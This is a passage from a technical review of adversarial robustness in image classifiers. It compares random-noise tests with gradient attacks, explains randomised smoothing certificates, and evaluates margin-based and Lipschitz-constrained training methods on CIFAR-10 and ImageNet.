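A high-margin group with a flip rate of 0.04% could thus contain one fragile image and 99 robust ones, or 100 images all easy to attack. The measured rates are even consistent with an adversary flipping all the high-margin labels and only 12 of the low-margin ones. That outcome is unlikely, but ruling it out requires information about individual images.

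The average flip rates still limit how many images can be close to the boundary. In the half-space model no flip rate exceeds 50%, so at least 12 of the 100 low-margin images must be within 0.5 of the boundary. Images closer than 0.1 have flip rates above 12.4%, so they can make up at most 47% of the low-margin group and 0.3% of the high-margin group. If the boundary is roughly flat, the measurement is therefore evidence that very fragile images were rare in the high-margin group. It is much weaker evidence about how many high-margin images an attack of the usual size could flip. Measurements by Paiton and colleagues suggest that such an attack could flip most or all of them, since all 100 images they tested in an ordinarily trained network were within 0.5 of the boundary.

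Publishing a flip rate for each image would identify the fragile images, but not how far the others are from the decision boundary. With the 10,000 noisy copies per image that Han and colleagues needed, an image at a distance of 0.29 would produce about four flips. Images at 0.4 and at 4 would both most likely produce none.

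## What random-noise tests can and cannot show about adversarial examples

Random noise is easy to generate and requires no access to a network's weights, so noise tests are an appealing substitute for attacks. If noise sometimes changes the label a trained network gives an image, there is probably an adversarial example nearby. But passing a noise test does not show that an image is safe, because the image can keep its label through thousands of noisy copies and still be vulnerable to a tiny, deliberately chosen change.

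### Errors in noise and the nearest adversarial example

If adding noise to an image changes its classification, this shows only that the decision boundary is no further from the image than the noisy copy is. A more useful estimate of the distance requires an assumption about the boundary's shape. The half-space model assumes that the boundary is flat. Under this model, if noise with standard deviation s = 0.1 changes the classification 1% of the time, the nearest error is only 0.23 from the image, although the noise typically has length 5.54 on CIFAR-10.

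Ford and colleagues tested this prediction on real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used projected gradient descent to search for the error nearest to the clean image. If the boundary is flat, the distance to that error should be 2.33 times the noise level. The networks included ordinarily trained and noise-trained models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained model for CIFAR-10. Most results were close to the prediction, although each plotted point was the median of 50 images and the search stopped at a distance of 1. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

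The formula can fit individual images less well, because how often noise produces one wrong label indicates only how close that class is. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise with s = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any wrong label found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

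Noise errors can be used to construct an adversarial example. For one CIFAR-10 image, noise with s = 0.05 caused errors about 1.7% of the time, which implies a boundary distance of 0.11, and the attack found an error at a distance of 0.12. Ford and colleagues averaged many misclassified noisy copies of the image. Most of the movement parallel to the boundary cancelled out, while the movement towards the boundary, which the copies had in common, remained. The average was also misclassified and was 0.33 from the clean image, compared with 2.8 for a typical noisy copy.

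The relationship fails for an adversarially trained MNIST network that resists small l-infinity perturbations but handles noise worse than an ordinary network. With Gaussian noise at s = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. With "pepper" noise, it scored 27.5% and the ordinary network 81.4%. Earlier research found that this network seems to apply a threshold to each pixel, which removes small changes but makes the network far from linear.

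This exception limits the use of noise tests to screen defences. Some published defences made gradients useless to attackers but left the adversarial examples in place. Ford and colleagues tested several such defences for ImageNet, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. They recommend distrusting any defence that fails this kind of test. Failure is a sensible warning sign because adding noise doesn't depend on gradients, but the MNIST network would also fail despite being more robust to small perturbations.

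### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

One link between noise errors and adversarial examples needs no assumption about the network. Take an image, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the network misclassifies. If μ is below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −s · Φ⁻¹(μ)

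The right-hand side is the half-space formula. For a given μ, a flat boundary gives the largest possible median distance from the noisy copies to the nearest error. With s = 0.1 and μ = 1%, for any classifier, at least half the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error.

However, the inequality bounds the distance to the nearest error from a typical noisy copy, not from the clean image. Suppose a classifier labels everything within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image correctly and everything further away incorrectly. At s = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies fall outside this ball, and a typical copy is 0.16 from an error, which satisfies the inequality. Yet the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, so it has no adversarial examples nearby. The claim that errors in noise imply adversarial examples near clean images therefore rests on measurements of real networks, not on this inequality.

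Ford and colleagues tested how close real networks come to the bound by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacking every copy with 200 steps of projected gradient descent. In all five networks, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error found was close to the maximum the bound allows. Adversarial training moved errors further from the noisy copies, mainly by making errors in noise rarer. Attacks overestimate distances, so the true medians may be further below the bound.

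According to the bound, even with very strong noise (s = 0.6), the error rate on noisy images must be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the median distance can exceed 5. An l2 change of that size can be almost invisible on ImageNet. Existing networks have far higher error rates. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of s = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

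### Robust to noise, vulnerable to attack

In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether noise can reveal images that an attack has already shown to be vulnerable. They divided CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, one for each pair of classes, and trained a separate convolutional network on each. Their attack computed the gradient once and tried 256 step lengths in that direction, up to an l2 length of 5. On average, it changed the predicted label of 79% of the test images that the networks had classified correctly.

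They then added 2,000 random perturbations to each vulnerable image, at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the length of the shortest successful attack on it. An image counted as sensitive to noise if even one of the 2,000 changed its label. The table gives the results for test images.

| Maximum noise length, relative to the attack | Images with at least one flip: median of the 45 problems | Lowest and highest |
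|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 0.06% | 0% and 0.26% |
| 2 times | 0.06% | 0% and 1.5% |
| 5 times | 2.1% | 0.1% and 16.6% |
| 10 times | 29% | 4.7% and 58.8% |

In a typical problem, 2,000 draws of random noise five times as long as the attack would miss about 98% of the vulnerable images. In two pretrained ImageNet networks, 94% and 97% of the images were vulnerable to the attack, but noise ten times as long flipped only 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable ones. Shorter noise flipped practically none.

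For a flat boundary, Sutton and colleagues prove that a perturbation drawn evenly from a ball of radius k times the boundary distance flips the label with probability at most

½ (1 − 1/k²)^(n/2)

where n is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 and k = 10, this is about one in ten million, so finding a flip in 2,000 draws should be extremely rare. Yet 29% of the images in the median problem had one. Most likely the attack, which searched along a single line, overestimated the boundary distance. If the true distance were 61% of the attack length, about half the images would have at least one flip at ten times that length. Boundaries that bend towards the images would also make flips more common.

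Sutton and colleagues also prove that high accuracy, vulnerability to attack and stability under noise can occur together in a very simple model. Each class fills a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, the centres are 2ε apart, and the classifier is a plane halfway between them. The balls overlap heavily when ε is small. In high dimensions, however, almost all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, so almost every point is about ε from the boundary, on the correct side. If the points are evenly spread over each ball,

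- the classifier mislabels at most ½ (1 − ε²)^(n/2) of them;
- an adversary with perturbations of length δ can cause errors on all but at most ½ (1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2) of them, for δ between ε and 1 + ε;
- random perturbations of length up to δ cause errors with probability at most (1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2).

When n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the classifier mislabels fewer than one point in ten million. An adversary using perturbations of length 0.2 can cause errors on all but one point in ten million, but random perturbations of length up to 0.5 cause errors at most 0.11% of the time.

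The theorem also covers data that are not evenly spread, by multiplying the bounds by a constant A that measures how concentrated the data are. The preprint of *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used Aⁿ instead, where n is the number of dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, even A = 1.01 would then multiply the bounds by about 2 × 10¹³ and make them useless. The 2024 version avoids this with a stricter condition on the data.

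This effect requires some distance between the data and the decision boundary. Sutton and colleagues replaced the balls with two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, with the boundary between them. As the dimension grows, the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero, and random perturbations of length 1 still flip more than 12% of labels. If a fixed distance separates the half-balls, the flip rate falls exponentially as the dimension grows. A distance from the boundary that protects an image from random noise can therefore be far too small to protect it from an adversary.

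### Why the two sets of results agree

Ford and colleagues conclude that errors on noisy inputs reveal adversarial examples, while Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is very inefficient at finding them. Their conclusions differ mostly because of the length of the noise relative to the distance to the decision boundary. In the linear example with a 1% error rate, the noise was 24 times that distance. In the experiments with 2,000 draws, the noise was at most ten times as long as the attack.

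In the half-space model with 3,072 input values, Gaussian noise whose typical length is k times the distance to the boundary flips the label with probability Φ(−55.4/k).

| Noise length divided by boundary distance | Flip rate | Expected flips in 2,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | below 10⁻²⁷ | practically none |
| 10 | about 1 in 70 million | 0.00003 |
| 15 | 0.011% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.28% | 6 |
| 24 | 1.0% | 21 |
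| 55 | 16% | about 310 |

Changes in the predicted class go from practically impossible to common as the noise grows from 10 to 24 times the distance to the decision boundary. For images with 150,528 values, like those in the ImageNet experiment, the noise must be about 170 times as long as that distance to change the prediction 1% of the time. Noise with a fixed standard deviation per pixel gets longer as the number of pixels grows, so it can still reveal a nearby boundary, while noise with a fixed total length becomes less likely to do so. Sutton and colleagues make the same distinction in a remark on their theorem.

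A tester who doesn't know the boundary distance can't choose this ratio in advance. Stronger noise makes flips more likely if the boundary is close, but it also damages the image and requires the flat approximation to hold much further from it.

### What no flips in 2,000 draws rules out

Suppose an image keeps its label in all 2,000 draws. If the true flip rate is q, the probability of this result is (1 − q)²⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the flip rate is at most about 0.15%.

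In the half-space model, a flip rate of 0.15% corresponds to a boundary about 3s away, so with s = 0.1 the test rules out a flat boundary closer than about 0.3. An adversarial perturbation of the usual l2 size, 0.5, might still succeed. Ruling out a flat boundary within 0.5 would take about ten million draws without a flip, and within 1.0, about 4 × 10²³.

Flip rates this low can be common. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network on noise with s = 0.1, and about 60% of the test images had an error rate below one in a thousand. For many of these images, 2,000 draws might produce one error or none.

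Unless we assume the half-space model, finding no flips doesn't rule out an adversarial example at any distance. The test hardly samples the space close to the image, because at s = 0.1 almost all noisy copies are between about 5.3 and 5.8 away. A network could mislabel every image at distances between 0.01 and 5, and the test would almost certainly find no errors. Testing with weaker noise would cover smaller distances, but it could still miss errors that occupy a tiny share of the directions.

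In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found errors in a trained network that random sampling had missed. The data lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network had to tell which sphere a point was on. It made no errors on 20 million random points, but an attack that could move points only along the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The random test used new data points instead of noisy copies of a single image, but random sampling can miss nearby errors in both cases.

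They also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary they could calculate exactly. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes and it had adversarial examples, but its estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or less. Twenty million random points would almost certainly produce no errors for either version, so the test couldn't distinguish the robust network from the vulnerable one.

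### Training for noise and training for attacks

Many systems face random disturbances but no adversary, so researchers also measure probabilistic robustness, the probability that a random perturbation leaves a correct prediction correct. For a correctly classified image, this probability is 1 minus the flip rate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the goal as robustness to most perturbations rather than all.

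*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods by this measure and by accuracy under attack, using 229 networks, seven datasets and ten network designs. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform, and the last two columns give the most it can change each colour value. The attack size was the usual 8/255, or about 0.03.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Labels kept, noise up to 0.03 | Labels kept, noise up to 0.12 |
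|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Emphasis on the worst random draws | 89.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 68.3% |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

The ordinary network shows that robustness to random noise does not imply robustness to attacks. About 90% of the images it classified correctly kept their label in at least 99% of random draws, yet AutoAttack made it misclassify every image at the same maximum change per value. Adversarial training greatly improved robustness to both noise and attacks. Training on uniform noise helped only with noise, leaving networks with almost no robustness to strong attacks on any dataset in the benchmark. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) likewise describes the worst-case robustness from training on random perturbations as near zero.

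The network trained with emphasis on the worst random draws classified 33.5% of images correctly under a 20-step projected gradient descent attack, but none under AutoAttack, which is stronger.

Adversarial training makes correct answers more stable under noise, but it also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Zhang and colleagues are therefore too generous when they describe the gain in noise robustness as coming "for free". The noise columns leave out this loss because they count only images that the network classified correctly without noise, while the attack column counts every image. Multiplying the noise results by accuracy on unaltered images gives a fairer comparison. With noise up to 0.03, the adversarially trained network then classifies about 84% of all images correctly, compared with 93% for the network trained on uniform noise. With noise up to 0.12, it classifies 80% correctly,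 the same as another network in the benchmark that was trained on Gaussian noise.

The half-space model helps explain why training on weak noise does so little against attacks. Uniform noise up to 0.03 has a standard deviation of only 0.017. Even if training reduced the flip rate to one in a million, a flat boundary could still be only 0.08 away in l2. An attack that shifts every value by 8/255 moves the input by 1.74. Ford and colleagues used stronger noise, with s up to 0.4, and saw a moderate improvement in adversarial robustness. At s = 0.4, a flip rate of 1% implies that the boundary is 0.93 away.

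The evidence on noise training is not entirely consistent, however. Sutton and colleagues trained networks on nine of their two-class problems with several kinds of noise. In all nine, the average successful attack on test images was shorter with uniform noise up to 0.1 than without noise. In the aeroplane-automobile problem, it fell from 1.25 to 0.69. Stronger noise usually lengthened the attacks again, but accuracy dropped. These averages exclude images on which the attack failed, so they are an imperfect measure of boundary distance, but they don't suggest that a little noise in training makes a network safer.

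### Randomised smoothing

Noise can nevertheless provide a mathematical guarantee, if the noise becomes part of the classifier. In randomised smoothing, a new classifier g adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the original network f on every copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a tight guarantee for this method. If f assigns the most common label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, then no l2 perturbation shorter than

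R = s · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the label that g returns. With s = 0.25 and p = 99%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58.

This is the half-space formula again, but here the half-space is the worst case, not an assumption. When an adversary moves the image by a distance t, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies may enter regions where f gives another label. Of all the regions that could contain a share p of the original cloud, a half-space facing directly away from the movement loses the most. Its share falls to

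Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − t/s )

This stays above one half as long as t is less than R. Any other arrangement of f's labels gives a value at least as high, so the most common label can't change within that range.

The radius is larger if the second most common label is known to be rare. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives this version as

R = (s/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

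where p₂ is the share of the second most common label. With s = 0.25, p = 70% and p₂ = 20%, the radius is 0.17, compared with 0.13 from p alone.

In practice, p has to be estimated from a limited number of noisy copies. If all 2,000 copies get the same label, p is at least 99.85% with 95% confidence, which guarantees a radius of about 3s for g. The same result excluded nothing about f without an assumption. With 100,000 identical labels, the radius is still only about 4s, so certifying much larger distances requires stronger noise.

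A low flip rate for f certifies g but not f itself. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that a small perturbation can change f's output arbitrarily, but can't much change a whole distribution of points around the image. In the earlier example, the network mislabels every image at distances between 0.01 and 5. With s = 0.1, practically all the noisy copies lie beyond distance 5 and could get the correct label. In that case g would have a certified radius of about 0.3 after 2,000 draws, although a change of just over 0.01 would fool f.

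Sutton and colleagues object that defences based on random noise need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, because flips are rare. This is a good objection to using noise to detect whether f is vulnerable, but it doesn't undermine the certificate for g. The certificate requires only a good estimate of how often f returns the most common label, and rare flips make the certified radius larger.

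A more serious limitation is that f must classify very noisy images well for the radius to be useful. A radius of 0.5 requires p to be 99.96% at s = 0.15, or 97.7% at s = 0.25. But the CIFAR-10 networks that Ford and colleagues trained with noise at these two levels classified only 77.5% and 62.2% of noisy test images correctly. The formula holds for any f, but useful radii generally require training on noisy images or another way of making f robust to noise.

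Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet against l2 perturbations smaller than 0.5. According to *RRISE* (2026), they used up to 100,000 noisy copies of each certified image, which would take more than 1,500 hours of GPU time for 50,000 images, or nearly two minutes per image.

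## Does training for larger margins make networks robust?

If small margins make labels easy to flip, training a network to have larger margins should make it harder to attack. Training this way tests the 2017 argument more directly than comparing images within one network, because researchers can choose which margin to raise and then attack the trained network. The outcome depends heavily on whether training raises the output margin or the boundary distance, and on how strong the attack is.

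### Larger leads with the same boundary

The easiest way to raise output margins is to scale up the scores, which does not move the decision boundary. A network can therefore reach the margin set by the loss without becoming more robust.

*Margin and Consistency Supervision*, from March 2026, tries to avoid this by adding two terms to the standard loss. One is a penalty of (1 − m)² on every image whose output margin m is below 1. The other penalises differences between the predicted probabilities for an image and for a noisy or blurred copy of it. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the average output margin rose from 2.31 to 3.64, while the length of the list of scores rose only from 12.4 to 13.1, so the leads did not grow just because the scores did. (The paper prints exactly the same two margins for a network of a different design, so at least one pair is probably a mistake.)

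For that other network, the estimated sensitivity fell from 4.87 to 3.52, so the ratio of margin to sensitivity more than doubled. But the estimate averages the effect of ten random perturbations per image, so it is weak evidence about the steepest direction, which an adversary would use. "Robust" in the paper's title refers to noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, and the experiments include no adversarial attack. The size of the gain is unclear even for these corruptions. In one table, a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images is 39.9% without the method and 43.5% with it, but in another the figures are 42.4% and 43.1%.

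### Hidden gradients

Scaling up the scores can also make a network look robust when it is not. Many attacks follow the gradient of the standard loss, which contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. With two classes, this factor is about e⁻ᵐ when the output margin m is large. An attack that uses only the signs of the gradient still works when the gradient is very small, but once m exceeds about 104, e⁻ᵐ rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic and the attack has no direction to follow.

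Multiplying all the scores by 52 raises an image's margin from 2 to 104 but doesn't change its distance to the boundary. An attack that followed the gradient of the margin instead of the loss would succeed as easily as before. This is an example of gradient hiding, in which a network's gradients are useless to an attack but there are still adversarial examples near the images. It can also happen when the loss is nearly flat around the images or changes erratically.

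AutoAttack makes gradient hiding easier to detect. It combines two versions of projected gradient descent with FAB and Square, which needs no gradients. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) cites a 2020 study in which AutoAttack's developers tested it on 49 published defences. For 48 of them, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for eight it was lower by more than 30 percentage points.

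An attack can also fail because the tester set it up incorrectly. In preliminary experiments, Khan and colleagues let the attack raise the whole training loss, including a penalty that had no effect on the network's predictions. The penalty hindered the attack and made the network look much more robust than it was.

### Dividing the lead by its gradient

Elsayed and colleagues proposed in 2018 to train on an estimate of the boundary distance. For an image x with correct class y and a rival class i, their loss is

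max( 0, γ + ( f_i(x) − f_y(x) ) / ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_y(x)‖ )

where γ is the desired distance. The fraction is the first-order estimate of the distance with its sign reversed. A correctly classified image therefore incurs a penalty only if its estimated distance is below γ, and a misclassified image incurs one larger than γ. The loss for the image is either the sum or the largest of these penalties over the rival classes.

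The earlier inputs A and B show how this differs from a loss on output margins. A has a larger output margin than B (2 versus 1) but a shorter estimated distance (0.1 versus 0.5). With γ = 0.3, A incurs a penalty of 0.2 and B none. A loss that required an output margin of 1.5 would penalise B but not A, even though A is easier to attack.

Scaling up the scores does not lower this loss, because it changes the lead and the gradient by the same factor. Computing the exact weight updates would require second derivatives, so Elsayed and colleagues treated the denominator as a constant in each update. This made little difference to accuracy on MNIST. But the updates then do not account for how changing the weights affects sensitivity, so they can raise the lead and the sensitivity together.

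Elsayed and colleagues also applied the loss to distances in the hidden layers, which worked better on MNIST than using the input distance alone. They tested their networks with the fast gradient sign method and its multi-step version. Their largest advantage over the usual training methods was 21% on MNIST, 14% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on ImageNet. The results were promising in 2018, but AutoAttack did not yet exist, and both attacks can fail when a network hides its gradients.

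### Training at the boundary

Max-margin adversarial training, the method of *MMA Training*, searches for the boundary instead of estimating its distance from the slope at the image. For each batch of training images, it works as follows:

1. Attack each correctly classified image with projected gradient descent.
2. Search along the line from the image through the attack's result for the point where the label changes. This point approximates the nearest point on the boundary.
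3. If the point is closer than a chosen cap, adjust the weights to lower the loss there, using the image's correct label.
4. Train on the unaltered images as well, including the misclassified ones.

Lowering the loss at a boundary point moves the boundary away from the image. If an update raises the output margin there from zero to a small amount c, the point is now on the correct side, and the boundary moves back by about c divided by the margin's slope at that point. With a slope of 5, raising the margin by 0.1 adds about 0.02 to the distance between the image and the boundary. Raising the margin at the image itself may not increase this distance.

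The unaltered images in step 4 also help projected gradient descent find the boundary. Without them, the loss became so flat around the images that the search worked less well, which would have weakened the training.

Ordinary adversarial training lowers the loss at a fixed distance ε from each image, regardless of how far the image is from the decision boundary. If the boundary is closer than ε, lowering that loss does not necessarily move the boundary farther away. In a test of whether this matters in practice, 37.8% of 500 CIFAR-10 training images were less than 0.05 from the boundary in l2 distance after adversarial training with ε = 2.5, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training with a cap of 3.0.

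The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that several networks classified correctly without an attack and under attacks of three l-infinity sizes. TRADES is a form of adversarial training with separate loss terms for accuracy and robustness.

| Training | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, size 8/255 | 85.1 | 67.7 | 46.5 | 12.3 |
| Adversarial, size 16/255 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 22.7 |
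| Max-margin, cap 12/255 | 88.6 | 68.0 | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Max-margin, cap 32/255 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 47.2 | 18.9 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 18.2 |

Max-margin training did well over a range of attack sizes without a careful choice of its margin cap. Adversarial training was more sensitive to the attack size used in training, and at 24/255 it failed, with only 10.9% accuracy on unaltered images. But at the usual size of 8/255, max-margin training was only about as robust as ordinary adversarial training, and TRADES was clearly better.

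The tests were thorough for their time, attacking each image with 320 runs of projected gradient descent, 310 of them computed on other networks and transferred. A gradient-free attack on 100 images found no adversarial examples that those runs had missed, which makes it less likely that the network only seemed robust because it hid its gradients.

### Moving the boundary away from the closest images

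A weight update can move the decision boundary away from one image and towards another. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics* (2023) measures this movement as the boundary's speed relative to an image. The speed is the rate at which training raises the output margin at the nearest boundary point, divided by the norm of the margin's gradient there. A negative speed means the boundary is approaching the image.

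The researchers took two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally and one adversarially, and computed the speeds during one step of adversarial training. Among correctly classified images within 8/255 of the boundary, 28.8% in one network and 29.4% in the other had negative speeds. The step moved the boundary closer to these images, making them more vulnerable, even though they were in the batch it was training on.

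Their method, dynamics-aware robust training (DyART), assigns each correctly classified image at distance R a cost of

e^(−αR) / α

if R is below a cut-off, and zero otherwise. The cost falls more steeply for images near the boundary, so an update that moves the boundary towards them must achieve more elsewhere to be worthwhile. The published settings make this preference mild. With α = 3 and a cut-off of 16/255, the slope is 1 at the boundary and 0.83 at the cut-off. The cut-off itself probably matters more, because it stops training from pushing away images that are already far enough.

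Finding the nearest boundary point for every pair of classes would take too long, so DyART replaces the highest rival score with a smooth function of all the rival scores. This function is never lower than the highest rival score, so the resulting distance never exceeds the true distance to the decision boundary. DyART also uses an exact formula for how the distance changes with the network's weights, whereas Elsayed and colleagues used an approximation.

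One DyART network reached a robust accuracy of 63.9% in tests by Ngnawé and colleagues, although its output margins did not reliably indicate which images were vulnerable. Its original training also used ten million synthetic images and averaged the weights over time, so the loss function was not solely responsible for the robust accuracy.

### From the simple loss to DyART

Brooks, Davel and Mouton tested the parts of DyART separately in *Does simple trump complex?* (August 2025). They trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 without the synthetic images or weight averaging. They started with the loss of Elsayed and colleagues, applied only to the input and the highest-scoring rival class, then added parts of DyART. For each method, the table shows the network that did best under APGD-CE, an improved form of projected gradient descent that follows the standard loss. The attack size was 8/255,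 and all figures are percentages.

| Training | No attack | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of Elsayed and colleagues | 87.4 | 14.3 | 0 |
| The same after a period of ordinary training | 86.4 | 27.6 | 0 |
| The same with an exponential cost and a weight of 1,000 | 83.6 | 49.3 | 0.13 |
| Loss of Elsayed and colleagues, distances from FAB | 85.2 | 5.4 | 0 |
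| The same with DyART's smooth boundary | 85.3 | 25.7 | 0 |
| DyART | 72.8 | 33.5 | 33.2 |

The network trained with the exponential cost was the most robust against APGD-CE, but AutoAttack made it misclassify almost every image. APGD-CE is one of the attacks in AutoAttack, so the other attacks must have found adversarial examples that it missed. Gradient hiding typically produces this pattern, although Brooks and colleagues do not discuss it. They conclude that a period of ordinary training and heavier penalties on small distances improve robustness, but these changes made practically no difference under AutoAttack.

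The exponential cost does not explain much of the APGD-CE result either. With the original weight of 25 on the margin term, the version with the exponential cost scored 26.8%, slightly below the version without it. Raising the weight to 1,000 increased the score to 49.3%. Choosing networks by their score under APGD-CE also favours those that happen to resist that particular attack.

DyART's two scores are almost equal, so its robustness appears real. Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART is robust because it uses an exact formula for how the weights affect distance. Their results support this, since better distance estimates alone did not help. But they did not test the formula separately from all of DyART's other features.

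### Making the output margin a certificate

A network with a small, known Lipschitz constant L cannot enlarge its margins just by scaling up its scores. A larger output margin m on a correctly classified image therefore guarantees more robustness, because no l2 change shorter than m/(√2 · L) can flip the label. With L = 1, a margin of 0.71 guarantees robustness to l2 changes of size up to 0.5, and checking this takes one pass through the network.

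Multiplying the spectral norms of an ordinary network's layers gives a value of L that is far too large. Designers of Lipschitz-constrained networks therefore make each layer's weight matrix orthogonal, or nearly so. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any distance, so its spectral norm is 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe three ways to impose such constraints:

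- Add a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, where W is the weight matrix. This only brings W close to orthogonal, so the constant is not exact.
- Train an unrestricted matrix θ and convert it into an orthogonal one, for example with the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ). For a 2-by-2 matrix, the result is a rotation, and training adjusts its angle.
- Start with an orthogonal matrix and follow a path through the set of orthogonal matrices at each update.

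A small Lipschitz constant isn't enough, because a network can satisfy the constraint with margins close to zero. Training therefore uses a loss that demands larger margins, such as

max( 0, √2 · L · ε − m )

This loss reaches zero once the image has a certificate for size ε. It can safely use the output margin directly because L is fixed here.

These networks have been hard to scale up. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that most had at most 32 million parameters and struggled to fit even CIFAR-100. Convolutions are one obstacle. Hu and colleagues prove that, for an image with one channel whose edges wrap around, a convolution preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore combines simple shifts with orthogonal matrices that mix the features at each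 position.

Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt networks with one to two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet against l2 perturbations of size 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz-constrained networks. Transformers remain difficult to certify because the standard attention layer multiplies parts of its input together and has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

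### Prototype classifiers and a sampled constraint

Khan and colleagues tried a constraint that takes less computation. Their classifier stores one example image, or prototype, for each class, and assigns an input to the class whose prototype has the closest features. Suppose an input's features are at distance 1 from those of the correct prototype and 3 from those of the nearest wrong one. A change in the input's features must then have length at least 1, half the difference between these distances, to flip the label. If the network that computes the features has Lipschitz constant 2, a change to the image must have length at least 0.5 to flip it.

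Training added Gaussian noise to each image and penalised the network if its features moved by more than 0.032 times the distance between the original and noisy images. This encourages a small Lipschitz constant but does not guarantee one. On CIFAR-10, 95% of the noisy copies still violated the constraint at the end of training, and the features moved by an average of 0.081 times the distance between the images. A deliberately chosen direction could stretch distances much more than random noise does, so the margins of these networks do not guarantee robustness.

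On MNIST, the constrained prototype network classified 52.9% of digits correctly under projected gradient descent at an l-infinity size of 0.20, while all the unconstrained networks scored close to zero. The C&W attack, which searches for the shortest l2 change that flips the label, needed changes with an average length of 2.93 with the constraint and 1.57 without it.

On CIFAR-10, the constrained prototype network was also the most robust of the six under projected gradient descent, but the C&W distance was 0.194 with or without the constraint. The constraint may have helped only against l-infinity changes, or projected gradient descent may have missed adversarial examples because it used a single random start. Khan and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which could help settle which explanation is right.

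### The cost in accuracy

None of these methods comes close to the most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's survey of RobustBench, which scores 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The comparison favours that network, because the leading RobustBench models are much larger than a VGG-16 and usually train on far more data. Certified l2 results are not directly comparable, because an l2 certificate of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 guarantees an l-infinity distance of only about 2.3/255. Even so, no experiment here shows that maximising distances directly works better than the best adversarial training under equal conditions.

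Training for larger margins usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Raising the cap in max-margin training from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered this accuracy by 4.2 percentage points and raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by 3.8. In experiments by Brooks and colleagues, DyART reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 16.4 points compared with ordinary training. Their most accurate DyART network classified 84.9% of unaltered images correctly but had almost no robustness to AutoAttack. When Khan and colleagues made their penalty 100 times as strong, accuracy fell by 0.4 points on MNIST, 11 on CIFAR-10 and 46 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

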